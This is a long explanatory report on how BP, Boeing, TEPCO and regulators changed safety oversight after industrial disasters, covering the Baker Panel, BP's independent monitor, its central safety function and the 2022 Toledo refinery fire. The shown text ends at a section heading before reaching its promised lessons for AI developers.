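# Safety governance reforms after disasters at BP, Boeing and nuclear utilities, and what they suggest for AI developers

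## Four disasters and how safety information reaches a board

Safety governance is how a company's directors and senior executives learn about dangers in its operations and decide what to do about them. Companies often change their safety governance after a disaster. They may make a board committee responsible for safety, hire outside experts, create a central safety department, or accept a monitor imposed by a court or regulator. BP made such changes after an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, and made more after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. Boeing also made such changes after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, as did the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) after the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face similar choices about who should oversee safety and what powers they should have.

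### The accidents

On 23 March 2005 operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have drained it stayed shut. A miscalibrated gauge showed the level below nine feet and falling, but it actually reached 158 feet, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Liquid poured through the relief valves into an old vent stack with no flare to burn it off, then shot out of the top and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the vent system, and injured about 180 other people. Warnings had been accumulating since 2002. Eight days before the explosion,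 the refinery's own safety plan listed a death at the site within 12 to 18 months as a key risk.

The Deepwater Horizon was a rig that BP had hired from the contractor Transocean to drill its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 the cement at the bottom of the well failed to hold back oil and gas. The crew had run a pressure test to check whether the well was sealed. One line showed no flow, but pressure on the drill pipe pointed to a leak, and the crew relied on the line's reading. Fluid left in the well had probably plugged that line, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). BP's supervisor on the rig spoke to an engineer on shore, but nobody halted the work. Gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17.

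Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in less than five months. The crashes killed 346 people, 189 on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and 157 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, a flight-control program that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought it. Business Jet Traveler reported from the congressional inquiry that Boeing had made faulty assumptions about how fast pilots would respond. According to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the same inquiry, people inside the company had raised concerns about MCAS, which Boeing either addressed inadequately or dismissed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee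 Report* (2020), also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft.

At Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, the earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators and the equipment that distributed their power. Without cooling, the cores of three reactors melted. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, far above the 5.7 metres the company had prepared for. Senior managers in the nuclear division asked for further study of the calculation method, and the company built no new sea defences before the disaster.

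### Process safety and personal safety

BP tracked safety at Texas City, and the refinery was doing well by the company's favourite measure. But that measure tracked personal safety rather than process safety. Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and releases from industrial plant. Personal safety concerns slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other injuries that mostly affect one worker at a time.

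On the Chemical Safety Board's advice, BP appointed an eleven-member outside panel under former US Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, explained why companies need to manage personal safety and process safety separately. Personal hazards are close to the worker and can be controlled with fairly simple measures such as training, machine guards and protective equipment. Process hazards arise in complex systems with many safeguards, from alarms and relief valves to inspection schedules and operating procedures, and several of these can decay for years without anyone getting hurt.

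The standard American measure of personal safety is the recordable injury rate, which is the number of recorded injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, or about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A refinery with 1,000 full-time workers and ten recorded injuries in a year would have a rate of 1.0. If its operators also overfilled a tower ten times that year and nobody got hurt, the rate would still be 1.0. BP's version counted deaths, but gave a death the same weight as any other injury.

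The injury rate was a very poor guide to process safety at Texas City, though there was some reason to think it might be informative. The Baker Panel believed that most personal and process safety accidents stem from weak management systems, so a company good at preventing one kind might be good at preventing the other. Managers at Texas City reported a "best ever" injury rate in July 2004. Yet leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 a year to 607 between 2002 and 2004, and three workers died in 2004 alone. The site also logged 48,000 observations of how people behaved at work that year, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the observation programme did not typically look at process safety or at management.

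Many other refiners did the same. Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* reports that a federal official criticized refiners for giving safety awards "based solely on a lack of slips, trips and falls". The industry's trade association had given its gold award for 2006 and 2007 to the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, where an explosion killed seven workers in 2010.

### One warning on its way up

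The warning at Texas City was roughly that the equipment was in poor repair, people worked around the procedures, and sooner or later something would blow up. It had to pass from operators through the site manager, the head of refining, the group chief executive and a board committee to reach BP's full board.

Much of the safety information never left the control room. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of the gauge in more than three quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records. The same vent system had also had eight earlier releases. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, three of them appeared in no BP database, and the company investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. Employees had reasons not to speak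 up. Some told consultants that they felt blamed when they got hurt, and that investigators were too quick to settle on operator error.

The site manager still heard the warning because he sought it out. In late 2004 he hired the Telos Group, a consultancy, to survey 1,080 employees and interview 112. The consultants reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". He accepted the findings. He had already argued with his superiors over a 25 percent budget cut and won back less than half of it. But when he summarised the survey for his supervisors on 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, he added that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

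His superiors in refining heard it too. At a meeting of BP's refining leaders in September 2004, a presentation classed Texas City as high risk. In February 2005 two refining vice presidents saw slides on the Telos findings, the three deaths of 2004 and the backlog of safety work. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining said the executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

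The warning weakened as it was reported above the refining division. BP's policy required each site manager to send an annual safety report to the group chief executive. In practice, the refining vice president's staff merged the refineries' reports, and the wider refining and marketing business then compiled its own version for the chief executive. The 2004 version claimed "real advancements" in safety but left out Texas City's three major accidents and three deaths.

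A further merged report went to the Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee, the board committee that monitored safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the safety reports sent to the board omitted the three accidents of 2004. But the Baker Panel quotes the committee's report for 2003, which mentions a fire at Texas City in early 2004 and attributes it to long-standing failures in process safety. The committee therefore heard of at least one of the accidents, but as an example of a group-wide problem that management said it was already fixing, not as part of one refinery's decline. The later reports gave the committee injury rates, which were improving, but no figures for overdue inspections or losses of containment, which management had said in the 2002 report it would track. Even the report for 2005 described BP's performance, excluding the Texas City explosion, as consistent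 with its improving trend.

At board level, no director had the job of checking how well BP prevented major accidents, and none had a background in refinery operations or process safety. Less is known about this last step than about the others, because the panel never dealt directly with the board and worked from committee reports, extracts from minutes and interviews with executives.

Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" information about process risk, as Claims Journal (2007) reported. These two failures need different reforms. Information that is lost when staff merge reports needs a new channel. But the refining executives had the information and gave more weight to a reassuring number, and a new channel would have brought them the same information. Similarly, TEPCO's senior nuclear managers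 had the tsunami estimate and put off acting on it. On the Deepwater Horizon, the sign of danger reached only the rig and an engineer on shore, with hours to spare at most, so no report to a board could have helped that night.

### Advising, auditing, stopping and compelling

People who oversee safety can hold very different powers, and companies tend to describe all of them as "oversight".

An adviser, such as the Chemical Safety Board, can only recommend. The Board does not issue citations or fines, and the Baker Panel was formed because BP agreed to the Board's recommendation. An auditor compares what a site does with a standard and records the gaps, which does little good unless somebody checks that the site closes them. The Baker Panel found that BP's US refineries decided for themselves when a finding was closed, and that nobody from outside reviewed the decision until the next audit,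 typically three years later. In 2005, auditors at the Cherry Point refinery in Washington state found that staff had still not tested the fire-water systems in two units, repeating a finding from 2002. Staff had closed the earlier finding, in the auditors' words, "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance".

Stop authority is the recognised power to halt an operation, a shipment or a release on safety grounds. Texas City had a version of it on paper, a checklist that managers were supposed to sign before a startup to confirm, among other things, that everyone who did not need to be nearby had left. Nobody carried out any of the steps for the startup of 23 March. The Telos consultants also collected stories of workers who pointed out dangerous conditions that were not fixed because "the unit cannot come down now".

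Regulators, prosecutors and courts have the power to compel companies to act. After the explosion, the federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), fined BP $21 million and required it to hire an outside expert in process safety. OSHA already had these powers before the explosion. In 1992 it cited a similar vent stack at the same refinery as unsafe, but withdrew the citation in a settlement. At least ten people died at the site in the 20 years before the explosion, and OSHA collected $77,860 in penalties there over that period.

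### What a reform adds to the chain

Each reform after these disasters added a person or group to the route that safety information takes from the plant to the board. For example, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing Names New Safety Panel* (2019), Boeing created a board committee to oversee safety in the design, manufacture and delivery of its products, while a separate proposal for a company-wide safety organization went to management. What each new person or group can do depends on whom it reports to, what it can see, what it can stop, and who can abolish it.

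An older arrangement at Texas City shows why each of them matters. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP, had a central process safety group under a senior vice president. After the merger, BP dismantled Amoco's central safety structure, which saved money, and left much of the work to individual sites and a voluntary committee. The refinery kept a small process safety group, with a manager and four coordinators. For several years this group reported to a department that served several plants, and it had no direct line to the head of the refinery. It could see overdue inspections and unfinished repairs, but those figures did not count towards anyone's bonus. It oversaw the review of 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year, but the superintendent of each area gave the final approval.

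The main arrangements compare as follows in their usual form. Individual companies depart from it.

| Arrangement | Reports to | Can see | Can stop | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | Full board | What management sends, plus what members ask for or find on visits | Nothing directly; it can press the board to instruct the chief executive | The board |
| Independent reviewer | Board or senior executives, sometimes the public | Whatever the terms of appointment allow | Usually nothing | Whoever made the appointment, or the end of a fixed term |
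| Central safety function | Chief executive or another senior executive | Its own audits and data from the sites | Operations, if the company grants it stop authority | The chief executive |
| Monitor | Court, prosecutor or regulator, and often the company too | Records and staff, under a legal order or agreement | Usually nothing directly; an adverse report can bring penalties | The authority that imposed it, or the end of a fixed term |

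When the tower overflowed, BP already had a board committee that monitored safety. The committee reported to the right people, but it depended on summaries from the managers it was supposed to oversee.

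## BP after Texas City: a board committee and a five-year independent expert

In 2007 BP's board hired a retired oil executive to check on its American refineries for at least five years. He reported to the directors, not to the refining managers whose combined summaries had hidden the decline at Texas City. The idea came from the Baker Panel, which BP set up while the Texas City refinery was still having serious accidents.

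### How the panel came about

On 28 July 2005, four months after the explosion, a hydrogen fire broke out at Texas City. Another serious incident followed on 10 August. A week later the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which was still investigating the explosion, urged BP's board to commission an independent panel. This was the first urgent recommendation in the agency's eight-year history, according to its *BP Transcript 1*, the record of a public meeting. The agency doubted BP's oversight of all its US refineries and thought the company's culture "may have tolerated serious and longstanding deviations from good safety practice". BP agreed the same day and named the panel's members in October.

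Three of the eleven came from politics: Baker, the former US senator Slade Gorton, and Sharon Priest, a former Arkansas secretary of state. Four had worked in chemicals or refining: Dennis Hendershot, a process safety engineer; Isadore Rosenthal, who had also served on the Chemical Safety Board; Paul Tebo, formerly head of safety at DuPont; and L. Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips executive. Glenn Erwin monitored refinery safety for the steelworkers' union and had worked at Amoco's chemical plant in Texas City. The other three came from other fields. Admiral Frank Bowman had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Nancy Leveson studied system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Douglas Wiegmann specialised in human error in aviation and medicine.

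BP paid for the panel and could comment on the accuracy of its report, but the members alone decided its contents. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt acknowledged BP's funding but still judged the panel's work thorough, independent and credible.

The panel visited the refineries, held public meetings in the towns around them and interviewed refinery staff and corporate managers. It surveyed the workforce about process safety, sent in technical consultants, and asked other companies how they managed the same hazards. Its charter barred it from assigning blame or repeating the Chemical Safety Board's search for the causes of the explosion. The charter also limited its review of operations to BP's five US refineries, which left out the company's oil wells and its plants abroad.

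### What the panel found

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five sites: Texas City, Carson in California, Cherry Point in Washington, Toledo in Ohio and Whiting in Indiana. Workers and managers trusted each other at Cherry Point and, for the most part, at Carson, but not at the other three, although relations were improving at Texas City and Whiting. Trust did not guarantee good practice, since staff at Cherry Point had closed an audit finding on fire-water systems without doing the tests. The panel saw poor operating discipline and tolerance of serious departures from safe practice at every site.

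BP had adequate rules for much of its process safety work, but the refineries did not follow them on time. They fell behind on equipment inspections, on critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices, and on near-miss investigations. Head office added to the problem by launching more initiatives than refinery staff could keep up with. Some employees worked a lot of overtime, and plant managers changed jobs often. BP's refining business had no senior leader dedicated to process safety. The panel could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety work.

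Many of these weaknesses were already known. In 2000 BP had a series of process accidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, and the panel concluded that the company had never fully applied the lessons at its US refineries.

### The ten recommendations

The panel asked BP to:

1. Lead on process safety from the board and chief executive down, and set goals for it.
2. Build a single process safety management system, meaning a routine for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work.
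3. Make sure that everyone from executives to contractors knows enough about process safety.
4. Develop an open and trusting safety culture at each refinery.
5. Spell out what managers at each level must do about process safety, and hold them to it.
6. Give refinery managers better-coordinated expert support.
7. Track leading indicators, which measure the state of safeguards before an accident, and lagging indicators, which count accidents and releases afterwards.
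8. Set up an effective system of process safety audits.
9. Have the board monitor progress with outside help, and report on it publicly.
10. Become a recognised industry leader in process safety.

The ninth recommendation called on BP's board to monitor how well the company carried out the panel's recommendations, including the detailed commentary attached to each, and the ongoing process safety performance of its US refineries. For at least five calendar years, the board was to engage an "independent monitor" to report to it annually on BP's progress with the recommendations. The board was also to report publicly on that progress and on process safety performance.

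The panel called this person a "monitor", but the monitor would be appointed by BP's board rather than by a court or regulator. The board could let the appointment lapse after five years. The monitor's duty was narrower than the board's because it covered only progress with the recommendations, not the refineries' overall safety performance. The panel wanted the arrangement to last because it expected the sense of urgency to fade. It warned BP not to let the work slip when refining profits fell or managers changed.

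### Duane Wilson's job

The board chose Wilson, a member of the panel, and he started on 1 May 2007. He knew the industry from 40 years at Conoco and its successor ConocoPhillips, where he had managed refinery engineering. From serving on the panel, he also knew what it had meant by each recommendation, but this meant he was checking BP against recommendations he had helped to write.

When it announced Wilson's appointment, BP (2007) said he would assess progress at the five refineries and report to the chairman of the board's Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, the successor to the committee that had monitored safety before the explosion. The board would get a report at least once a year, and the committee would publish one based on his assessment. A problem at one refinery could therefore reach a director without first passing through the refining division and the chief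 executive's office. But Wilson's job was only to assess and report, so if a refinery fell behind, the directors had to press the chief executive to act.

BP also changed what the committee received from management. After hiring Wilson, the company created a quarterly report of safety indicators known as the Orange Book. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) lists measures that BP said it now reported quarterly, including overdue inspections, losses of containment, fires, gas releases and progress on assessing the risk of major accidents. According to the Baker Panel, BP had already increased its monitoring and reporting of overdue inspections and losses of containment between 2001 and 2003. The Chemical Safety Board had asked BP in 2007 to make its executives use such indicators, and in 2013 it accepted, based on information from BP, that they did.

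Directors went to see for themselves as well. The committee visited Texas City in February 2010, according to BP's annual report for that year.

### The 2009 fine

Federal inspectors were less satisfied with Texas City, but they were working from a different list from Wilson's. In September 2005 BP had settled with OSHA over the explosion. The settlement required BP to hire an outside expert to audit matters such as pressure relief, alarms and startup procedures. It also required a first report within six months of the expert's hiring, then two half-yearly progress reports and a final one.

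BP did much of this work. In a later agreement with BP, OSHA (2010) accepted that the company had completed about 660 corrective actions. The company had shut down the unit that exploded and corrected more than 300 other deficiencies.

Claims Journal reported that in September 2009 OSHA sent the refinery an eight-page letter listing overdue work, including 138 checks of pipe thickness. These checks show whether corrosion has thinned a pipe before it leaks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites other OSHA warnings from the same period. Four years after an explosion in which instruments misled operators, BP had not finished identifying which alarms in each unit were critical to process safety. It had also chosen instruments to control some known hazards but had not installed them or did not have them working.

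At the end of October OSHA announced penalties of about $87 million. OSHA said that BP had failed to deal with safety problems identified after the explosion (McCulley, 2010, *Macondo mess triggers BP shakeup*). After its inspection, the agency alleged 439 "willful" violations, its term for breaches that an employer commits knowingly or with plain indifference. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay $50.6 million for the hazards it had failed to correct, then the largest penalty anyone had paid in OSHA's history.

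In *CSB Statement Following OSHA BP Citations*, John Bresland (2009), chairman of the Chemical Safety Board, noted that the citations were not yet final but said they strongly suggested that BP "has yet to achieve an effective safety culture" in process safety. Three more workers had died at the refinery since the explosion. One was a supervisor killed in a process safety accident in January 2008, when the top blew off a nearby steel filter housing in a unit just across the road from the one that exploded. An earlier death was not a process safety accident. OSHA's *Timeline of Events Related to the BP Texas City Refinery Monitoring Inspection* records that a scissor lift crushed a contractor's employee against a pipe rack in July 2006.

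The fine does not prove that Wilson missed anything, since his task was to track BP's progress on the panel's recommendations, not on the OSHA settlement. But the two overlapped. In 2006 the panel had found overdue inspections and problems with critical alarms across BP's refineries, and in 2009, two years into Wilson's term, inspectors found both at Texas City. BP had not finished the work, despite better reporting to the board and a settlement that let OSHA fine it for what it left undone.

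### A director who knew refineries

In March 2007 the Chemical Safety Board also recommended that BP's board appoint an additional non-executive director (one who was not also a manager) with professional experience of refinery operations and process safety, who would join the safety committee (recommendation R11).

Wilson, as an outside expert, reported on a set list of recommendations, whereas an expert director takes part in the board's decisions on budgets, strategy and executives' pay, and can question any figure that management presents. Such questioning is relevant to the second failure before the explosion, when executives who had been warned about Texas City were reassured by its injury rate. Someone has to recognise when a figure is the wrong measure, and the agency argued that directors without the right background might have to rely on a company employee to point out the gaps.

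BP agreed with the aim but did not make the appointment. It instead offered Wilson, the Orange Book, a top-level management committee on operational risk, and a wider role for the board's safety committee. In October 2009 Bresland was still pressing for the appointment, which he said would put process safety expertise "at the highest level of decision-making". When the Macondo well blew out in April 2010, BP had no independent director with a background in refinery operations and process safety.

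Bowman, the admiral from the Baker Panel, became a director in November 2010 and joined the safety committee, according to BP's 2011 annual report. He knew process hazards well, but from naval reactors rather than refineries. In May 2016, nine years after making the recommendation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed it as an "acceptable alternative action". Its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* gives the reasons: BP had added several directors with relevant expertise, the safety committee regularly reviewed leading and lagging indicators, and an independent refinery expert was advising it.

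Five weeks earlier, the same agency had criticised BP's "resistance" to this recommendation in its report on Macondo. The two positions are compatible because BP's board in 2016 had expertise that its board in April 2010 lacked. The closure is therefore not evidence that the alternatives were good enough before the blowout.

### The well outside the remit

Wilson was three years into his appointment when the Deepwater Horizon exploded. The accident happened in a part of BP that neither he nor the Baker Panel had a mandate to examine.

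When the panel's report came out, BP promised to develop plans for applying the lessons of Texas City beyond its refineries. It relied mainly on a company-wide safety management system, called the operating management system. By the end of 2009, the system covered every refinery and petrochemical plant that BP ran, and 47 of 54 sites in exploration and production. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the Macondo well had benefited little. The system's introduction lagged behind the well's planning and drilling, and BP did not carry out its process for assessing major accident risk there. In 2008, BP managers had proposed dividing responsibility for safety barriers in detail between the company and its drilling contractors in the Gulf of Mexico, but BP did not pursue the proposal.

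The agency also noted that none of the safety committee's independent members had a professional background in offshore drilling, so they were poorly placed to notice gaps in the information they received. The agency compared them with the directors of the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where a methane explosion killed miners in 2010. None of Pike River's six directors had worked in underground coal mining, and the board's safety committee had not met for 13 months.

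This criticism is fair, but R11 would not have solved the problem, because the Chemical Safety Board had asked for a director who knew refineries. The panel's charter was also limited to refineries, because the agency was investigating a refinery accident and asked BP for a panel on refineries. BP accepted that limit, and so did the panel when it designed Wilson's job.

Other organisations also applied the findings. The Department of Energy (2007) sent a summary to its facilities and told its contractors to learn from it, because they had faced similar safety conditions. Many oil companies voluntarily audited their process safety, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion*.

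In BP's defence, the reform was meant for refineries, and refineries did improve. Tony Hayward, then chief executive, told shareholders in the 2009 annual report that reported major incidents in refining and marketing had fallen by 90 percent since 2005. The Chemical Safety Board objected that he gave neither the number of incidents nor any comparison with other companies. He also measured from the year of the explosion, which would make almost any later year look better. The only measures in the same report that BP described as relating to safety were injury rates, oil spills and greenhouse gas emissions. Given the hundreds of repairs at Texas City, the refineries were probably safer in 2009 than in 2005, but BP published too little to show by how much.

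It is unclear whether a wider remit would have prevented the blowout. An expert who reported once a year could not have corrected the crew's reading of a pressure test. But a counterpart to Wilson for drilling could have told the directors well before that night that BP was drilling a difficult well without fully applying the risk controls it had developed after Texas City. The directors might still have done nothing, since even at Texas City, where they had Wilson, inspectors found serious hazards uncorrected.

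After the blowout, an evaluation of the board's work called for more site visits and for detailed briefings on major operations, including exploration and production. The new chief executive, Bob Dudley, set up a safety division with staff at exploration projects and refineries.

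## BP after Deepwater Horizon: a central safety function with power to intervene

Unlike Duane Wilson, BP's new Safety and Operational Risk division could stop work. Dudley announced the division on 29 September 2010, two days before he became chief executive. Oil & Gas Journal reported that it had its own experts inside BP's operating units and authority to intervene in all of the company's technical activities. It covered the whole company, including the wells that Wilson and the Baker Panel had no mandate to examine.

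### How the function worked

Mark Bly headed the function and reported directly to Dudley, according to SHP's *BP launches new safety unit* (2010). He did not answer to the heads of drilling, production or refining, whose operations he was supposed to check. His staff set common standards for those operations and audited whether each site met them.

The function was fully operational by June 2011. PropertyCasualty360 reported that BP said it would have more than 500 specialists attached to the businesses to "guide, advise and, if necessary, intervene". BP's annual report for 2010 described the function as a check independent of the managers who run wells, platforms and refineries. Those managers remained accountable for operations.

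Before the Texas City explosion, the refinery's process safety staff had no direct line even to the head of the refinery. Specialists from the new safety function also worked alongside site staff, but they belonged to a department whose head could take a dispute to the chief executive.

Splitting the work this way creates a risk that site managers and specialists will each assume the other is watching a hazard. Norway's offshore safety regulator found a similar problem when it reviewed past accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) cites the regulator's conclusion that phrases such as "responsibility rests with the line" are too vague for managers to know which risks they are accountable for.

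Bly was also an awkward choice to lead the function because he had been part of the management that failed to prevent the accident. He had headed BP's safety functions since March 2008, according to ISHN's *BP names new safety head* (2013), so he held that post when the Macondo well blew out. He then led BP's internal investigation, so few people at the company can have known the accident better. BP published his findings, known as the Bly report, on 8 September 2010 with 26 recommendations, and three weeks later Dudley put him in charge of the new function.

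The chief counsel of the presidential commission on the spill traced all the technical failures at Macondo to management errors by the companies involved, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). BP had changed the well's design and procedures up to the last minute without properly assessing the risks, and had not adequately supervised its contractors. An engineer embedded with the drilling team might have caught some of these problems, but only with the authority to delay late changes until someone had assessed the risks.

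### When the engineer and the manager disagree

Suppose one of Bly's specialists on an offshore platform finds that the firefighting water pumps are unreliable. The platform manager agrees that they need repair but wants to wait for the planned shutdown in two months, because stopping production now would be expensive.

The specialist can do more than argue with the manager and write a memo, as an ordinary adviser might. BP's common standards set the condition the pumps must be in, so the manager cannot treat the matter as a difference of opinion. If the manager still refuses, the specialist can go to superiors in the safety function, who can raise it with the manager's superiors. If the two sets of superiors also disagree, Bly and the head of production can each put their case to Dudley.

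In its announcements, BP gave the power to intervene to the safety function as a whole. It did not specify whether one engineer could order a halt, or whether production on the platform would continue while a dispute went up the company. If production continues by default, a manager can keep it running by prolonging the dispute, even if the safety function eventually prevails.

BP did stop work in some cases. Dudley said in 2011 that the company had shut down a production platform to repair its fire-water pumps, and a producing field to work on the condition of a pipeline. It had also turned away drilling rigs that did not meet its standards, or was negotiating changes to such rigs. These decisions reduced BP's production or delayed its drilling, so they are better evidence of change than a new organisation chart. But Dudley did not say whether Bly's staff had overruled anyone, and the site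 managers may have agreed to every stop.

In all of these cases, people also had days or weeks to discuss problems with the equipment. The crew on the Deepwater Horizon had hours at most to recognise that their pressure test had failed. An embedded specialist could have helped only if they had been on the rig, understood the test and been willing to stop the job.

### A new structure for exploration and production

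When Dudley announced the safety function, he also split BP's upstream business, which finds and produces oil and gas, into separate exploration, development and production divisions. Their heads joined the top management team that reported to him, and Andy Inglis, who had run the upstream business, left. Dudley said the split would build specialist expertise over the long term and make accountability for risk clearer. It also removed a layer of management between the people responsible for wells and the chief executive. BP also began reviewing how it managed contractors and rewarded staff.

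In February 2013 Bob Fryar, the head of the production division, succeeded Bly and also reported directly to Dudley. Fryar understood BP's operations and the pressures on the people running them. But he was now responsible for checking the division he had just run, including his own decisions.

BP could make such an appointment because it had created the function itself, whereas it had accepted outside monitors under a 2012 plea agreement with US prosecutors. One chief executive could give the function staff and support its decisions to stop work, but a later one could shrink it without asking anyone outside the company.

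### What the board could see

The function reported to the chief executive, so directors still depended on management for much of what they knew. In its 2016 report on Macondo, the CSB criticised the boards of BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, for publishing too little about process safety for shareholders to judge how well each company was controlling the risk of a major accident. Both companies had met the legal requirements for disclosing safety information.

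Transocean's record was the worse of the two. In its annual report for 2009, the company told shareholders about its "best-ever" injury rate, 0.77 incidents per 200,000 hours worked, although four of its employees had died in accidents on its rigs that year. It lost the Deepwater Horizon in 2010 but still described the year as its best ever for safety by two of its own measures. The board's health, safety and environment committee met once that year, while its audit committee met 17 times.

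A review that Transocean commissioned shortly before the blowout found that almost everyone interviewed on the Deepwater Horizon felt able to raise safety concerns and expected the rig's managers to act on them where they could. But the crew believed they had little influence over the division or head office. They trusted their own managers more than many workers at Texas City trusted theirs, but had no more reason to think that a warning would reach top management.

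After the blowout, BP gave shareholders much more detail about major hazards, contractors and operational risk in its annual reports for 2011 to 2014. Ceres, a group that presses companies on environmental risk, examined reports for 2010 from the ten largest publicly owned oil companies. It rated BP's disclosure on deepwater drilling as good in four categories out of five. But Ceres found that even the best reports described policies without giving investors the figures to tell whether those policies worked.

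The CSB thought BP's board was still less effective at oversight than it might have been, even with the substitutes it had offered for a director who knew refineries. As an example of more active oversight, the agency cited the British utility Scottish Power, which held monthly meetings, from individual facilities up to the board, to review process safety data. It also cited the engineering company Amec, where the director responsible for safety visited at least one site a month and discussed safety with local managers. Directors who visit sites can compare management's figures with what they find there.

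Outside experts disagreed about BP's safety culture. Kathleen Sutcliffe, who assessed it for BP in the litigation over the spill, concluded in 2011 that the company had created a "well elaborated safety culture", citing its efforts to learn from incidents and improve its procedures. Patrick Hudson, another expert witness, wrote that BP's culture had continued to encourage excessive risk-taking in pursuit of commercial targets. The CSB noted that Sutcliffe's assessment did not examine whether BP had followed its own risk policies at Macondo. That omission matters because BP had good written policies before both disasters.

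### The Toledo fire

On 20 September 2022 two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, died in a fire at the refinery near Toledo, Ohio. Both worked for BP, which ran the site for a joint venture with the Canadian company Husky. The fire was the deadliest accident at a BP-operated refinery since Texas City, according to the CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

The trouble began that morning with a leak of naphtha, a light and highly flammable liquid distilled from crude oil. About 25 minutes before the leak became a serious spill, an operator said over the radio, "I don't know how much longer this pipe can take this." Staff shut down the damaged unit after the pipework failed, but kept a nearby crude oil tower running. Hart Energy (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that supervisors made that decision. The tower was unstable for the rest of the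 day, and its emergency relief valves opened several times.

That evening a control-room operator was trying to lower the level in a drum that collected naphtha from the crude tower. He opened a valve that sent the naphtha to another tower, which was handling only vapour at the time. Within about 14 minutes that tower was close to overflowing through an open bypass pipe. The naphtha then ran into a drum that normally held fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers. In about seven minutes it filled the part of the drum that the gauges could measure.

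The operator asked the workers outside to check the drum, and they began draining it by hand. But naphtha was flowing towards it at more than 18,700 barrels a day, and the closed drain to the flare system could remove only about 9,800. The brothers were told over the radio to drain the drum as fast as they could, and they opened more valves and removed a metal cover, releasing naphtha onto the ground. The vapour ignited at about 6:46 p.m.

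#### Everyone could stop the work

Toledo's written rules gave every employee and contractor the right and the responsibility to stop unsafe work. Some operating procedures also allowed qualified operators to shut down a unit. Some workers told investigators that they had used this authority before. The night-shift coordinator ordered a shutdown of the refinery once he knew that liquid had entered the fuel gas pipes, but it was too late.

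Nobody stopped the work in time because the people in charge did not realise how serious the situation was. One control-room operator called it a "normal upset" and thought the crew could bring it under control. The control system recorded 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, or about five a minute. An operator facing that many alarms is unlikely to pick out the one that calls for a shutdown.

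The CSB concluded that the authority to stop work is a last resort, since it requires one person to object during an emergency, often against a group's view. It recommended that the refinery's new owner train people to use this authority, particularly when many alarms sound at once. It also called for automatic controls that would prevent overfilling before anyone had to decide whether to stop work.

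#### The central function had written the guidance

BP's Safety and Operational Risk group had issued guidance on protecting vessels from overfilling. Acceptable methods included automatic systems that cut off the flow, and alarms that prompted an operator to act, provided the operator would have enough time to respond.

Toledo relied on alarms, operators and pressure relief valves. The relief valves protected the tower from excess pressure but could not stop liquid from escaping through the bypass. In 2016, engineers designing the unit that contained the tower considered an automatic shut-off that would have closed the naphtha valve when the level in the tower got too high. The project notes described it as "good design" but not a required safeguard, and the refinery never installed it.

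The guidance gave sites a choice, and the Toledo refinery chose the option that depended most on people. That might have been reasonable if operators had known what to do, but the refinery gave them no written instructions for handling a high liquid level in the fuel gas drum. Its hazard reviews had not adequately covered what could go wrong if the drum filled with flammable liquid and someone had to drain it. A central function with the power to audit and intervene could have challenged the choice at any point before the fire.

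BP had an even clearer warning in November 2019. After the refinery lost steam pressure, an operator opened the same valve and naphtha flowed through the bypass into the same drum. That time, the operators closed the valve before any liquid reached the furnaces. The refinery investigated using the Five Whys method, in which investigators keep asking why each event happened until they reach a root cause. The investigators recommended two actions to prevent plugging in another piece of equipment but none to prevent another overflow.

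#### Seventeen years after Texas City

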